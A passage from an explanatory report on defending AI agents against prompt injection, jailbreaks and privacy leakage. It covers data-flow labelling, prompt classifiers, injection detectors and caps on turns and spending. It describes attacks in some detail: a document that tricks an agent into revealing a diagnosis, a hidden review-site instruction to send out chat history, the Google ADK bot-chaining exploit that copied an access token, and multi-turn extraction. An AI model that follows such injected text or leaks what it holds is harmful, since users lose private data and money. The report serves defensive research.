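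Learning the rules from only two users did little harm. When GPT-5 represented the other two, 9.09 per cent of privacy attacks succeeded. The plans weren't much worse either. With both firewalls, GPT-5 completed 95.63 per cent of the required parts of the plan, compared with 96.58 per cent without them, and its choices scored slightly higher. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed about 4 percentage points less. These figures have the same limitation as those from the security tests, because the seller was attacking throughout.

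### Tracking private data as it moves

Some agents can't work from coarse facts. An assistant that answers the traveller's email has to read the actual messages, including the one from her doctor, before it writes to anyone else. The system then has to control where it sends what those messages contain.

Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, built a system called FlowSeal for this. Like FIDES, it puts labels on data, but it is meant to stop outsiders from talking the agent into a disclosure, and Shim and colleagues leave prompt injection to other defences. It works as follows:

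1. The owner, or a program that reads existing access settings, registers each sensitive record along with its owner and the people who may receive it.
2. Ordinary code notes which records the agent reads. A summary of two records inherits the restrictions on both.
3. The code stops every outgoing message or document edit before it takes effect. It allows those addressed to approved recipients and blocks those addressed to banned ones.
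4. If the recipient is unknown, a separate model compares the proposed text with the protected records and answers only "safe" or "blocked".
5. If the text is blocked, the agent can ask the owner for permission to share the record.

FlowSeal checks text that the counterparty has influenced, so it has some of the weaknesses of a filter on replies. But the counterparty can't persuade the code to skip the check, and the checking model never reads the counterparty's conversation with the agent. The model also compares the text with the protected records, so it doesn't have to guess what might be secret.

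One attack in the study shows why the records help. An agent holds a man's mental-health diagnosis, and his ex-wife wants to know it. She shares a document that lists true and false statements about him and asks the agent to delete any that don't match its records. The agent deletes the false ones, and the remaining statements reveal the diagnosis, even though the agent has written nothing about it. This attack obtained 75.6 per cent of the private items when the defence was a set of detailed instructions to the model, and 2.3 per cent when it was FlowSeal.

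FlowSeal leaked between 0 and 3.3 per cent of the items across all the attacks that Shim and colleagues tried. It completed 72.4 per cent of harmless tasks, close to the 75.9 per cent of the best competing defence. Shim and colleagues also tested part of the design by Abdelnabi and colleagues, leaving out its Data Abstraction Firewall because they assumed that the agent needed the full data. That version leaked far more than FlowSeal, but the result doesn't count against coarsening because the firewall was off.

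Shim and colleagues prove that private content can't reach an unauthorised recipient unless the checking model makes a mistake, so the guarantee depends heavily on that model. When they removed it and let all messages to unknown recipients through, leakage in one attack rose from 0.5 to 24.9 per cent. When they blocked all such messages instead, the agent completed none of the harmless tasks.

The paper reports that the checker's main weakness is paraphrase, and predicts that an attacker could split a fact across several messages that each look innocent. Its new attacks were designed to defeat instructions given to the agent, so an attacker who targeted the checker would probably do better.

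### Details that are too fine

Abdelnabi and colleagues examined every privacy attack that succeeded despite both firewalls. In most of them, the assistant shared the right kind of fact in too much detail. For example, it mentioned rock climbing and scuba diving when "high-risk adventure activities" would have been enough, or gave an exact sum when a range would have done.

Nearly all the rest involved free text inside a permitted field. The insurance rules allowed "recent claim history", but the underlying records described particular pieces of equipment and what they cost, so sharing the field revealed those details too. These cases happened because the rules were too loose, not because the attacker had manipulated the firewalls.

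The designer could restrict the rewriting model further by borrowing from the language converter. The model would have to choose each coarse fact, such as an age band, a region or a type of activity, from a fixed list, and code would delete anything else. A claim history could then include "one claim, under 1,000 euros" but not a description of the stolen bicycle. The model could still choose the wrong item, and the list would suit users with unusual needs badly.

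Deleting a fact is also sometimes better than making it vaguer. Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting*, searched for the least that users could reveal in their prompts without getting worse answers. When they asked language models to predict this minimum directly, the models tended to make details vaguer and so shared too much. The system should check whether the traveller wants help with transport before it turns her address into "the Paris area", and delete the address if she doesn't.

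### Hints

An agent can also reveal part of a secret without stating any of it. *MAGPIE* (Juneja, Pasupulati et al., 2025) tested this with 200 invented negotiations, each among three to seven agents. Each agent had private facts that affected what it could accept, and none was told to attack the others. GPT-5 then read each transcript and judged whether a reader could infer each private fact, fully or in part.

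Partial leaks were far more common than full ones. When the agents had to work out for themselves what was private, those running on GPT-5 partly leaked 25.0 per cent of the facts and fully leaked 10.1 per cent. Instructions that named the private facts and the penalties for revealing them halved the full leaks, to 5.0 per cent, but reduced the partial leaks by only a fifth, to 20.0 per cent. With the same instructions, agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro partly leaked 40.5 per cent and fully leaked 10.2 per cent.

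Juneja and colleagues give the example of a chairman who supports funding a project because he expects a personal donation in return. He partly leaks this secret if he says that the project's success would help his finances and career. A filter that searches replies for the words of the secret would miss that remark. A test that counted only full leaks would have missed four fifths of GPT-5's leaks under explicit instructions. The agents in these tests knew their full secrets, so the results don't show how giving them less detailed facts would have affected their hints. Some of those hints came from the way the agents bargained.

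### Identification from several coarse facts

Facts that are harmless on their own can identify someone when combined. Abdelnabi and colleagues describe a family of four whose records the firewall has reduced to a few general statements. The remaining details include a departure from the Paris area, two adults with a teenager and a younger child, a need for wheelchair access, a strawberry allergy, and two days in June when they can't travel.

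Suppose that the Paris area has 5 million households. The shares below are invented for illustration:

| Fact | Share of households | Households that still match |
|---|---|---|
| Departing from the Paris area | | 5,000,000 |
| Two adults, a teenager and a younger child | 1 in 25 | 200,000 |
| Needs wheelchair access | 1 in 100 | 2,000 |
| Has a strawberry allergy | 1 in 50 | 40 |
| Not available on 10 and 12 June | 1 in 20 | 2 |

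Together, the five vague facts narrow the possibilities to two households. The calculation multiplies the shares as if the facts were unrelated, which is rarely quite true, so the real number could be higher or lower. To name the family, the seller would also need other data containing some of the same facts, such as a customer list or public posts.

The danger is greatest while the family is still comparing offers, because the assistant may describe them to a dozen sellers when they will book with only one. That hotel will usually learn their name at booking anyway, and can then connect the allergy and the wheelchair to it.

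The firewall makes each fact vaguer separately, without accounting for what the facts reveal in combination. Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest that the firewall could describe a rare allergy more vaguely when a small region is also disclosed. They also point out that vague facts narrow down who a person could be less than exact ones would, and that the converter's fixed fields limit which facts the two sides can exchange.

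The order in which the assistant reveals facts also matters. If it withholds the strawberry allergy until the family has chosen a hotel, the other sellers can narrow the field only to about 100 households (5,000,000 ÷ 25 ÷ 100 ÷ 20) instead of two. A program could keep a running estimate of the number of matching households and ask the user before it became too small. The program would need realistic figures for how common each fact is, and nobody has good figures for most combinations.

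### When the assistant lacks a fact it needs

Every restriction on data will sometimes remove something useful. In tests by Bagdasarian and colleagues, the ordinary Gemini Ultra agent correctly answered 98.9 per cent of the plain questions it should answer, while AirGapAgent answered 88.7 per cent. The extra protection therefore caused roughly one in ten legitimate questions to fail. A hotel that asks whether the traveller can climb stairs might get no reply and give her a fourth-floor room in a building without a lift.

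The assistant may also make up an answer. Bagdasarian and colleagues count an invented answer as a successful defence, which is reasonable when the question is improper. But if the hotel needs her arrival time to keep reception open, a made-up time is worse than none. The system should therefore tell the assistant that it has withheld some facts, and code should stop the assistant from entering values that the user never supplied.

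When a requested fact is missing, AirGapAgent can ask the user, who decides whether the request is reasonable. This handles unexpected requests well if it happens rarely. But the seller can then try its excuse on the user, and, as with CaMeL, she may start approving every request if she gets too many.

FlowSeal has the opposite problem of asking too seldom. Shim and colleagues tested the defences on legitimate requests that the data's owner would approve if asked. With FlowSeal, only 32.7 per cent of the private items reached the person who should have had them, compared with 61 to 86 per cent with the other defences. The agent often didn't ask the owner. The 72.4 per cent for harmless tasks doesn't reflect this problem, because those tasks required no private information.

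More capable models may cope better with missing facts. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-5 maintained the quality of its answers at 85.7 per cent redaction, while Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, did so only at 19.3 per cent. However, they tested chat prompts and exam-style questions. A capable model can often answer a medical question without the patient's name, but no model can work out when a guest will arrive without being given that information.

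The hotel needs some exact details, such as the traveller's full name and perhaps her passport number, but the assistant doesn't need to read them. Once she has approved a booking, ordinary code can copy them from her records into the hotel's form, so the assistant never sees them and can't reveal them to anyone.

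## Screening messages with classifiers

Forms, numbered answers and coarser facts all limit what reaches the agent. A shop that lets customers write freely can only partly use these methods, because its agent has to read complaints to answer them. With a classifier, the agent can read a customer's own words, but only after another model has classified them as acceptable.

Most classifiers score how likely each message is to be hostile, and software acts on any message that scores above a threshold. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless messages. A catch rate therefore means little without the false positive rate, the share of harmless messages that the classifier flags.

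### What the classifier reads

An input classifier reads the customer's message before the agent does, so it can stop an attack before it has any effect. However, it has no information about what the agent would do with the message.

An output classifier reads the agent's draft reply and can catch another customer's address in it, whatever trick led the agent to include it. But some replies are hard to interpret without the message they answer. If someone asks whether Mrs Laurent still lives at 14 Mill Lane, the draft "Yes, she does" confirms where she lives without containing her name or address.

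An exchange classifier evaluates the message and the reply together, so it can detect that "Yes, she does" is a disclosure. It has more text to process, and it can't fully assess the exchange until the agent has begun to answer.

### What happens when it fires

The simplest response to flagged text is to block it. This works well for a web page the agent can do without, but a customer whose message is blocked gets no help. He also can't clear up the misunderstanding, because the agent never sees what he wrote.

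The system could instead rewrite the message, deleting the suspicious sentence and passing on the rest, so that an honest complaint still gets through. But the model that does the rewriting is exposed to the hostile text, and it may miss an attack spread over several innocent-looking sentences. The Language Converter Firewall goes further and keeps only the information that fits a predefined form.

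A member of staff will usually judge a flagged message better than software can, but staff time is expensive. Ending the conversation is the most effective way to stop a persistent attacker, but it also does the most harm if the customer is honest. A milder response would be to continue without the refund tool, so that the customer could still ask about opening hours while staff handled the refund.

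The response to a flagged message has to come in time to prevent harm. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (Ho, Khushu and Raza, 2026) proposes metrics for evaluating defences against fraudulent video and voice calls, and gives no credit for an alert that arrives after the victim has complied. When Anthropic tested the classifiers described below, a fault in the surrounding software let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged a reply.

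### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic built its Constitutional Classifiers to stop users from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They guard against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give answers its developer trained it to refuse. The main concern is universal jailbreaks, which work on most questions in a field. The classifiers protect the public from users, but the shop could use the same method to protect itself, since the method doesn't depend on the subject.

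Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe the training:

1. The developers write a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. In the version for chemical weapons, explaining the properties of household chemicals is permitted and purifying restricted chemicals is forbidden.
2. A language model without training in refusal writes questions and answers of both kinds.
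3. Other programs vary these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and combining them with known jailbreaks. A model also invents new attacks.
4. The developers train one model to judge prompts and another to judge replies, adding ordinary harmless text to reduce false alarms.

The output classifier updates its score with every token of the reply, predicting whether the finished text will be harmful. If the score passes the threshold, the reply stops there. Because the classifier checks the reply as it is written, the user can start reading at once.

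A shop could write its own constitution, which might permit angry complaints and forbid messages that claim a manager's authority. Sharma and colleagues found that the list of permitted content was essential for avoiding needless refusals.

For the main test, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 took an active part, and Anthropic estimates that they spent more than 3,000 hours on it. They had to get answers to ten forbidden questions. None of their 113 reports answered all ten in even half the detail that an unguarded model would give.

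However, the prototype would have refused about 44 per cent of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which made it unusable as a product. A later version raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points, though it increased the compute needed by 23.7 per cent. In an automated test, the model refused over 95 per cent of jailbreak attempts with this version, compared with 14 per cent without it. But the strong result against human attackers in the bounty programme came from the prototype, not from this version.

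*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic next changed its classifiers to counter two kinds of attack. Attackers had learned to scatter a harmful request through a long, harmless-looking prompt, or to have the model reply in a code that made sense only alongside the prompt. Anthropic replaced the separate input and output classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and reply together. It was harder to fool but took 50% more compute to run.

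To save money, the researchers added a cheaper classifier that reads everything and sends only suspicious exchanges to the expensive one. A false alarm from the first classifier uses some extra computing time but doesn't cause a refusal by itself. In the final version, the first classifier is a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that the guarded model already computes as it writes. The probe passed on about 5.5 per cent of traffic, and the system combined both classifiers' scores to decide whether to refuse.

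| System | Computing cost (earlier design = 100) | Traffic refused | Serious flaws per million attack queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 18.7 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 8.9 |
| Two exchange classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 0.036% | 8.8 |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 5.1 |

A serious flaw here is an attack that gets the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The savings are large and clear, but the differences in robustness among the last three systems are not, because they rest on two, five and one flaws respectively. Testers found the final system's single flaw in about 198,000 attempts over 1,736 hours, and they found no universal jailbreak. But experts outside the bounty programme, using automated tools and considerable effort,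 did find universal jailbreaks for the version with two exchange classifiers.

A shop will probably refuse more than 0.05 per cent of its messages, because a customer lying about a missing parcel can use the same words as one telling the truth. Questions about nerve agents are easier to screen for with few refusals, since few people ask a chatbot about them and those who do use distinctive words.

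### Detectors for prompt injection

Other classifiers screen for text meant to take control of an agent. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source system from Meta that includes two such classifiers. PromptGuard 2 is a small model that checks text from users and tools for typical attack wording, such as an order to ignore earlier instructions. AlignmentCheck uses a large language model to judge whether the agent's reasoning and actions still serve the user's request.

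In one example, a travel assistant opens a review site containing a hidden instruction to send the user's chat history to an attacker. If PromptGuard 2 detects the instruction, the system drops the page before the assistant reads it. If PromptGuard 2 misses it and the assistant starts summarising old chats in the middle of planning a holiday, AlignmentCheck should detect the change of purpose and stop the assistant.

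Chennabasappa and colleagues applied both classifiers to recordings of ten models at work on AgentDojo:

| Defence | Attack success rate | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6% | 47.7% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 7.5% | 47.0% |
| AlignmentCheck | 2.9% | 43.1% |
| Both | 1.8% | 42.7% |

PromptGuard 2 barely reduced the number of tasks completed. AlignmentCheck stopped more attacks, but it also blocked more legitimate work and ran much more slowly. All the attacks used a single template written in advance, so the results are weak evidence about other attacks.

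Before using AlignmentCheck, the shop would have to change it to compare the agent's actions with the shop's refund policy. AlignmentCheck currently compares them with what the user wants, but the hostile party here is the user, so an agent that pays a dishonest customer the refund he asked for is doing what the check requires.

Meta designed PromptGuard 2 to detect only explicit attack techniques, so it lets ordinary persuasion through. Meta narrowed the scope because the first version, which was meant to flag any attempt to redirect an agent, raised too many false alarms. That version had no information about what the user or the application intended. *PromptShield* (2025) reports a test in which it caught only 12.8 per cent of injections at a false positive rate of about 1 per cent.

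Newer detectors do better on some tests, but their results depend heavily on the test. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) compared fifteen detectors on AgentDojo, BIPIA and τ-bench. BIPIA hides instructions in emails, tables and answers about code. τ-bench simulates customer service for a retailer and an airline, and Liu put the attacks in product names, which a seller on a marketplace could write. The first three columns of figures give the share of injections caught when the detector flagged 1 per cent of harmless texts. The last column gives the share of harmless AgentDojo tasks in which the detector, at its default threshold, raised at least one false alarm.

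| Detector | AgentDojo | τ-bench | BIPIA | Harmless tasks flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard (2025) | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% | 59.8% |
| PromptGuard 2, larger version (2025) | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% | 2.1% |
| Wolf Defender (2026) | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% | 3.1% |
| Horizon-Labs (2026) | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% | 0.0% |

PIGuard scored best on BIPIA, but its developers had trained it on text from that benchmark, and it missed nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo. It also gave the highest possible attack score to a tool's harmless message, "Password updated." It wrongly flagged about 30 per cent of tool results, and because a task usually needs several results, the false alarms affected about 60 per cent of tasks.

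Horizon-Labs did best on both agent benchmarks, although Liu found none of the benchmarks' attacks in the training data checked. Its developers had trained it on instructions planted in documents and tool results, which resemble what an agent reads. Liu therefore advises companies to choose a detector trained on inputs like those their agent reads, and to measure false alarms on their own agent's data. The shop should also test the detector on customers' messages, since Liu planted attacks only in material that an agent looks up.

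A detector can miss attacks if it is set up carelessly. In a small test in *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026), PromptGuard 2 flagged all three blatant attacks but none of 19 bundles of files prepared for attacks on agents. The test cut each bundle off after 512 tokens, so the detector may never have received the hostile part. Meta instructs users to split long texts into pieces of that length and check every piece.

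### Why most flags are false

Suppose that the shop receives 100,000 messages, of which 100 are hostile. Its classifier catches 95 per cent of the hostile ones and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest:

- Hostile messages flagged: 100 × 0.95 = 95
- Harmless messages flagged: 99,900 × 0.01 = 999
- Total flagged: 1,094

Only 95 of the 1,094 flagged messages, or 8.7 per cent, are hostile. This share is the classifier's precision. If π is the share of messages that are hostile, then:

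precision = (π × catch rate) / (π × catch rate + (1 − π) × false positive rate)

If the shop blocked every flagged message, it would stop more than ten honest messages for each hostile one. Reading them all at two minutes each would take staff about 36 hours. Catching every hostile message would hardly help, since it would flag only five more. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.05 per cent would reduce the false alarms from 999 to about 50, and two thirds of the flags would be right.

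Published tests tend to hide this problem because they contain so many attacks. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, examined eleven evaluations and found that attacks or other anomalies made up between 16 and 86 per cent of the mixed test sets. They calculated that if only 2 per cent of sessions were attacks, one of their own detectors would have a precision of 7.6 per cent, even though it ranked a random attack above a random harmless session about 88 per cent of the time. The precision of AlignmentCheck's released instructions, run on an open model, would be 9.6 per cent.

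False alarms are also unevenly distributed. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) tested detectors on harmless prompts about security, chosen because they resemble attacks. One detector scored above 0.98 out of 1 on F1, a standard measure that combines catch rate and precision, yet it flagged about a third of these prompts. Training on more harmless lookalikes nearly eliminated the false alarms for prompts of the kind the researchers had constructed, but not for prompts from public collections. The shop might similarly keep flagging a customer who often writes messages like "ignore my previous message, the parcel has arrived".

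The shop can improve precision by screening only the kinds of message that could lead to a loss. If 5,000 of the 100,000 messages ask for refunds, and 80 of the 100 hostile messages are among them, the same classifier would flag 76 hostile messages and about 49 harmless ones. About 61 per cent of its flags would then be right. It would not check the other 20 hostile messages, which is acceptable only if they can't lead to a payment or a disclosure.

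### Attackers who keep trying

An attacker who keeps trying is more likely to get past a classifier, just as they are more likely to overcome a model's own resistance. If the classifier misses 5 per cent of attacks, 20 independent attempts have about a 64 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95²⁰). An attacker who learns from each failure should do better.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero, but attackers who adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them. Four of the 12 were detectors, including PIGuard and a version of PromptGuard. Attacks succeeded 71 per cent of the time against PIGuard and more than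 90 per cent of the time against the other three. Combining several filters didn't solve the problem either.

This is strong evidence that a low attack success rate on a fixed list of attacks shows very little, but weaker evidence about how much an ordinary shop would suffer. Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers a lot of computing power, and the automated attacks on detectors could see the detector's score after each attempt. They were testing whether each defence could be broken and didn't try to measure how hard that would be. They still consider detectors "useful—but limited", because detectors are easy to add and stop unsophisticated attacks.

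Defenders of classifiers reply that what matters is how much effort an attack takes. In *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026), an automated attack got past Constitutional Classifiers, but it took about 660,000 queries. These raised so many flags that many real services would have banned the account, and a system that looks for patterns across many messages might have detected the attack sooner. The one serious flaw in Anthropic's final system took 30 hours to find. Getting past a classifier can also make the model's answers worse. When Cunningham and colleagues tried two jailbreaks on Claude Opus 4, its score on difficult science questions fell from 74 per cent to 49 per cent with one and 32 per cent with the other.

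This reply is convincing in the shop's case. A 30-euro refund is not worth 30 hours of effort, and closing an account at the third flag would reduce the chance of success in the example above from 64 to 14 per cent (1 − 0.95³).

This argument is less convincing when attackers can practise elsewhere. Anyone can download PromptGuard 2, test thousands of messages against it, and send only one that passes, so the shop would see no flags. The attacker would still have to fool the agent itself, but could practise on that too if they knew which model the shop used. Attackers can also open new accounts, or plant text in web pages, which leaves the shop no account to ban. And 30 hours is not much time to spend on an attack if success would expose thousands of medical records.

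### When a classifier is the only option

When a company's agent talks openly with the public, a classifier is often the only way to check what people write to it. A shop can use a form for refunds, but a form can't cover questions such as why a new lamp hums or whether it would suit a damp bathroom. The shop also can't restrict its customers to a list of people it trusts.

The same is true when the reply itself is harmful. Instructions for making a weapon are dangerous even if the agent has no tools, so removing its permissions wouldn't help. The shop has a smaller version of this problem if its agent promises a customer a discount that the shop may have to honour.

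Even in these cases, the refund cap and limits on what the agent can read allow the classifier to be less strict. The shop can set a high threshold, which lets some attacks through but spares most honest customers. It would have to set the threshold low if those limits weren't in place, and a patient attacker could still find a message that passes.

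## Limiting whom the agent talks to, and for how long

A patient attacker can get past a classifier by sending many messages, so it helps to limit how many messages one person can send. The shop can also limit who may write to its agent, how much money the agent can pay out in a day, and how long a conversation can last. Ordinary code can enforce these limits, because it only has to compare identifiers, count and add.

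### Approved lists and verified identity

The strictest limit lets the agent talk only to approved parties. The traveller might approve six hotels and two booking sites, and code would drop messages from anyone else before her assistant reads them. She would miss offers from hotels she hasn't heard of. A milder version lets unknown hotels send a quote through a form but allows payments only to approved hotels.

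The list is useless if a stranger can impersonate someone on it, so code should check permanent account numbers rather than display names. When two companies' agents deal with each other directly, the hotel's system can sign each message with a secret key, and the traveller's system can check the signature against a public key it stored when she approved the hotel.

A valid signature shows that someone with the hotel's key sent the message and that nobody has altered it since. The hotel may still be dishonest, or its agent may be following instructions from a hostile web page it has read. The assistant should therefore withhold the traveller's budget and medical records even from an approved hotel.

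Verified identity also makes the other limits harder to evade. A cap of 20 messages per account does little if an attacker can open a new account for free. The shop could limit messages per order number instead, since a customer has to buy something to get one.

### When a trusted account passes on a stranger's command

Google develops its Agent Development Kit, a set of tools for building agents, in a public repository on GitHub. In June 2026, one agent there read bug reports, which anyone could file, and posted comments analysing them. A second agent, which could write code and propose changes, started only when an owner, member or collaborator of the project posted a particular command.

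*I'll Just Call You* (Lisichkin, 2026), a report for the security company Pillar Security, described a way around this restriction. The public agent posted comments from an account called adk-bot, which had collaborator status. An outsider could file a bug report that led the public agent to post the command, and the second agent would start because the command came from a collaborator. The Hacker News explained that the check covered who had posted the command but not whether an outsider had manipulated that account.

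The second agent then also read the outsider's text. Google had limited this agent to commands beginning with the names of two programs, but one of those programs can launch others, and no rule restricted which files the agent could write. In a demonstration, Lisichkin ran his own code and copied the bot's access token. The job also held a Google API key and a credential for Google Cloud.

Lisichkin had reported a similar weakness three days earlier, in which an agent that sorted proposed code changes could trigger a more privileged agent. In his copy of the system, the model at first ignored his injected instruction but complied when he presented the command as a routine step under the project's guidelines.

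The practical danger is less clear. Google told Lisichkin that code from the second agent would have gone through another internal review before reaching the codebase. It paid no reward for the earlier report, because a person would still have had to accept the malicious change. The bot token's exact permissions aren't public, and The Hacker News found no evidence of a real attack. Pillar sells security for agents, so it has a reason to emphasise the danger. However, Google deleted three of the workflows and acknowledged in its note on the deletion that they processed untrusted content with broad credentials.

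The shop would have the same weakness if its customer-service agent could request large refunds from a second agent that trusted any message from the shop's own account. A customer could then reach the second agent by persuading the first. Lisichkin's recommendations suggest four precautions:

- Give each agent its own account, with only the permissions it needs. If adk-bot had not been a collaborator, its command would have had no effect.
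- Require an approval that text can't produce. A member of staff could log in and press a button that approves one refund, for one order and one amount. The customer-service agent could write "approved" a hundred times without releasing any money.
- Treat any agent that reads strangers' messages as if a stranger controlled it. The refund agent should check the order and the amount itself, however the request reached it.
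- Have a person confirm steps that are hard to reverse. In Google's case, human review stood between the hijacked agents and the published code.

### Caps on the number of turns

In 2023 Microsoft limited the chat service in its Bing search engine to 5 turns per session and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and one reply. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* explained that very long sessions could confuse the underlying model. The company was trying to improve the answers and didn't mention attackers.

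Capping the number of turns can also improve security, because the risk of a leak builds up over a conversation as it does over repeated attacks. If the agent has a 2 per cent chance of leaking a secret in each turn, and the turns are independent, the chance of at least one leak is 18 per cent over 10 turns (1 − 0.98¹⁰) and 55 per cent over 40. Cutting the conversation from 40 turns to 10 would therefore reduce that chance by about two thirds.

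The turns of a real conversation aren't independent, as *Disclosure Audits for LLM Agents* (Das, Sandler and Fioretto, June 2025) shows. In this audit of conversational privacy, an agent received a person's records, a task, and a list of facts it must not share. In one scenario it represented a hospital and answered an insurer's questions about a claim. In the other it arranged a job interview around the candidate's calendar. A second model, posing as the insurer or the interviewer, had up to 100 turns to obtain one forbidden fact. A third model, which had been given the fact, checked after every turn whether the agent had revealed it.

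The researchers tried two attackers on 20 people's records in each scenario. The first planned a series of small steps towards the secret, and the second chose a new tactic after each reply. The first obtained the patient's family medical history in 65 per cent of conversations, and the second in 75 per cent. Each learned of the candidate's other job interviews in 55 per cent of conversations. They succeeded less often with confidential meetings, at 35 to 45 per cent.

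If the risk of a leak had been a constant 2 per cent per turn, 87 per cent of conversations would have leaked within 100 turns. Fewer of the confidential meetings leaked because the risk changed as the conversation went on. With the planning attacker, the estimated risk per turn peaked after 10 to 20 exchanges and then fell. Das and colleagues suggest that this attacker built up gradually to its real question and later became less inventive. With the reactive attacker, the risk was highest at the start.

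Some of the decline may have other causes. A conversation ended once the agent had completed its task, so the agent could no longer leak the secret. The agents that had kept the secret for 20 turns were probably also the least likely to reveal it in the next 20.

The position of the peak needs care too, because the researchers calculated the chance per turn from the share of conversations that had leaked so far:

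γₜ = 1 − (1 − Pₜ)^(1/t)

Here Pₜ is the share that had leaked by turn t, and γₜ is in effect the average risk per turn up to that point. Suppose that 30 per cent had leaked by turn 15 and 35 per cent by turn 100. The average would be 2.3 per cent per turn at turn 15 and 0.4 per cent at turn 100, because few new leaks occurred in between. The average starts to fall only when the risk on the current turn drops below it, so the most dangerous turns came before the peak. A cap of 20 turns would therefore come too late to stop most of these leaks.

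A much lower cap looks workable in these scenarios. When the other party was honest, the agents finished their tasks in 2 to 5 turns, except in two interviews where they refused too much. Attackers usually put off finishing the task, because the agent might then leave. A cap of 8 turns would have left honest parties some spare turns while ending many of the planner's attempts early. But an attacker who knew about the cap could hurry, and the reactive attacker's early success suggests that hurrying works.

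The audit is small, and both the agent and the main attackers ran on Qwen 2.5 32B, an older open model. The planner attacker's success rate for family medical history rose from 55 per cent with an 8-billion-parameter model to 90 per cent with a 70-billion-parameter one. The right cap for a current agent could be quite different.

### What a cap costs honest people

According to Microsoft, the vast majority of Bing's users found their answers within 5 turns, and only about 1 per cent of conversations had 50 or more messages. But Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further* reported a social media backlash against the limits and a first increase to 6 turns per session and 60 per day. By June 2023 the limits were 30 turns per session and 300 per day, according to Windows Central's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30*. Microsoft also added a turn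 counter, because people found it hard to tell when they would have to start again.

At a shop that has 100,000 conversations a year, a length cap that cuts off even 1 per cent of honest ones will affect about 1,000 customers. These will often be people who have the most complicated problems, or who write in a second language and need longer to explain. A traveller who uses a wheelchair, for example, may have to ask about the lift, the bathroom door and the bed height before she can book.

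The shop should base the cap on its own records of honest conversations, since a dispute over a damaged sofa takes much longer than a web search. The shop can show customers how many turns remain and pass the conversation to staff at the limit. It also needs to cap the length of each message, or the other party can fit ten questions into one turn.

### Retries and spending limits

An attacker can respond to a cap on turns by starting a new conversation. In the audit, Das and colleagues included an attacker, taken from earlier research, that sent single messages with no memory of previous ones. It had as many attempts as the other attackers had turns, but it obtained family medical histories in only 15 per cent of cases and nothing from the calendars. Repeated short contacts therefore seem less dangerous than one long conversation, though a real attacker could keep notes on its failed attempts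 and learn from them.

The shop should therefore count refused requests across conversations. After a third refused refund on one order, code could send any further request about that order to staff, so an honest customer who had mistyped his order number would still get help.

The agent's own retries need a limit too. Suppose the hotel's system reports that the payment failed and requests another attempt. If the first payment actually went through, a retry would charge the traveller twice. Code can prevent this by giving each booking a single payment reference and refusing a second payment under that reference until someone has checked the first.

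Spending limits have to cover total spending as well as each payment, since a scam like the one Zscaler found involves a payment of only a few dollars. With a limit of 50 euros per payment and no overall limit, 40 payments would use up the traveller's 2,000 euros. She could set limits per payment, per seller and for the whole trip. Code outside the model should add up the payments, including any still in progress, so that two bookings made at the same time can't both use the last 100 euros.

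The shop could still lose a lot of money through many small refunds. If 100 accounts each claimed 30 euros, it would lose 3,000 euros without exceeding its cap on any one customer. A total limit of 600 euros a day would stop this after 20 refunds, but an attacker could then use up the day's allowance and leave none for honest customers. Once the shop reaches the daily limit, the agent should pass claims to staff instead of rejecting them.

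### Starting each conversation afresh

Microsoft cleared Bing's context at the end of each session so that old material wouldn't confuse the model. Clearing an agent's context between sessions also removes hostile text left by a counterparty and keeps one customer's details out of the next customer's conversation. An attacker who has spent ten turns establishing a false story has to start again.

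But the agent forgets its suspicions too, which is how the impostor in the study by Shapira and colleagues succeeded on a second attempt. The system should therefore discard the text of the conversation, where a counterparty can hide instructions, and keep the facts that code can use, such as the account number, the number of refused requests, the money already paid, and whether staff have blocked the account.

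An honest customer may have to explain his problem again the next day. The shop can reduce this repetition by storing the order number and the status of his claim in fixed fields, which the agent can read without seeing the earlier messages.

### Ending a conversation

In August 2025 Anthropic let two of its models end conversations in its consumer chat service when users persisted with harmful or abusive requests. *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset of conversations* (2025) says the main reason was the models' possible welfare. Anthropic was highly uncertain whether the models had any moral status, but considered the feature an easy precaution. In tests, Claude Opus 4 had shown what Anthropic described as a pattern of apparent distress when users sought harmful content.

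The feature that lets the model end a chat would be a weak security measure, and security wasn't its main purpose. The model should use it only as a last resort, after several attempts to redirect the user, or when the user asks it to. Afterwards the user can immediately open a new chat, or edit an earlier message and continue from there. An attacker could edit the message that led to a refusal and try different wording, so a shop shouldn't let the public edit earlier messages.

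The feature also depends on the model's judgement. When a reporter tried to trigger it for The Decoder's *Claude models can now end conversations with abusive users*, the model kept chatting. That was one informal attempt, and the model may have been right to continue. But a counterparty who can persuade an agent to give a refund can probably also persuade it to stay in the conversation.

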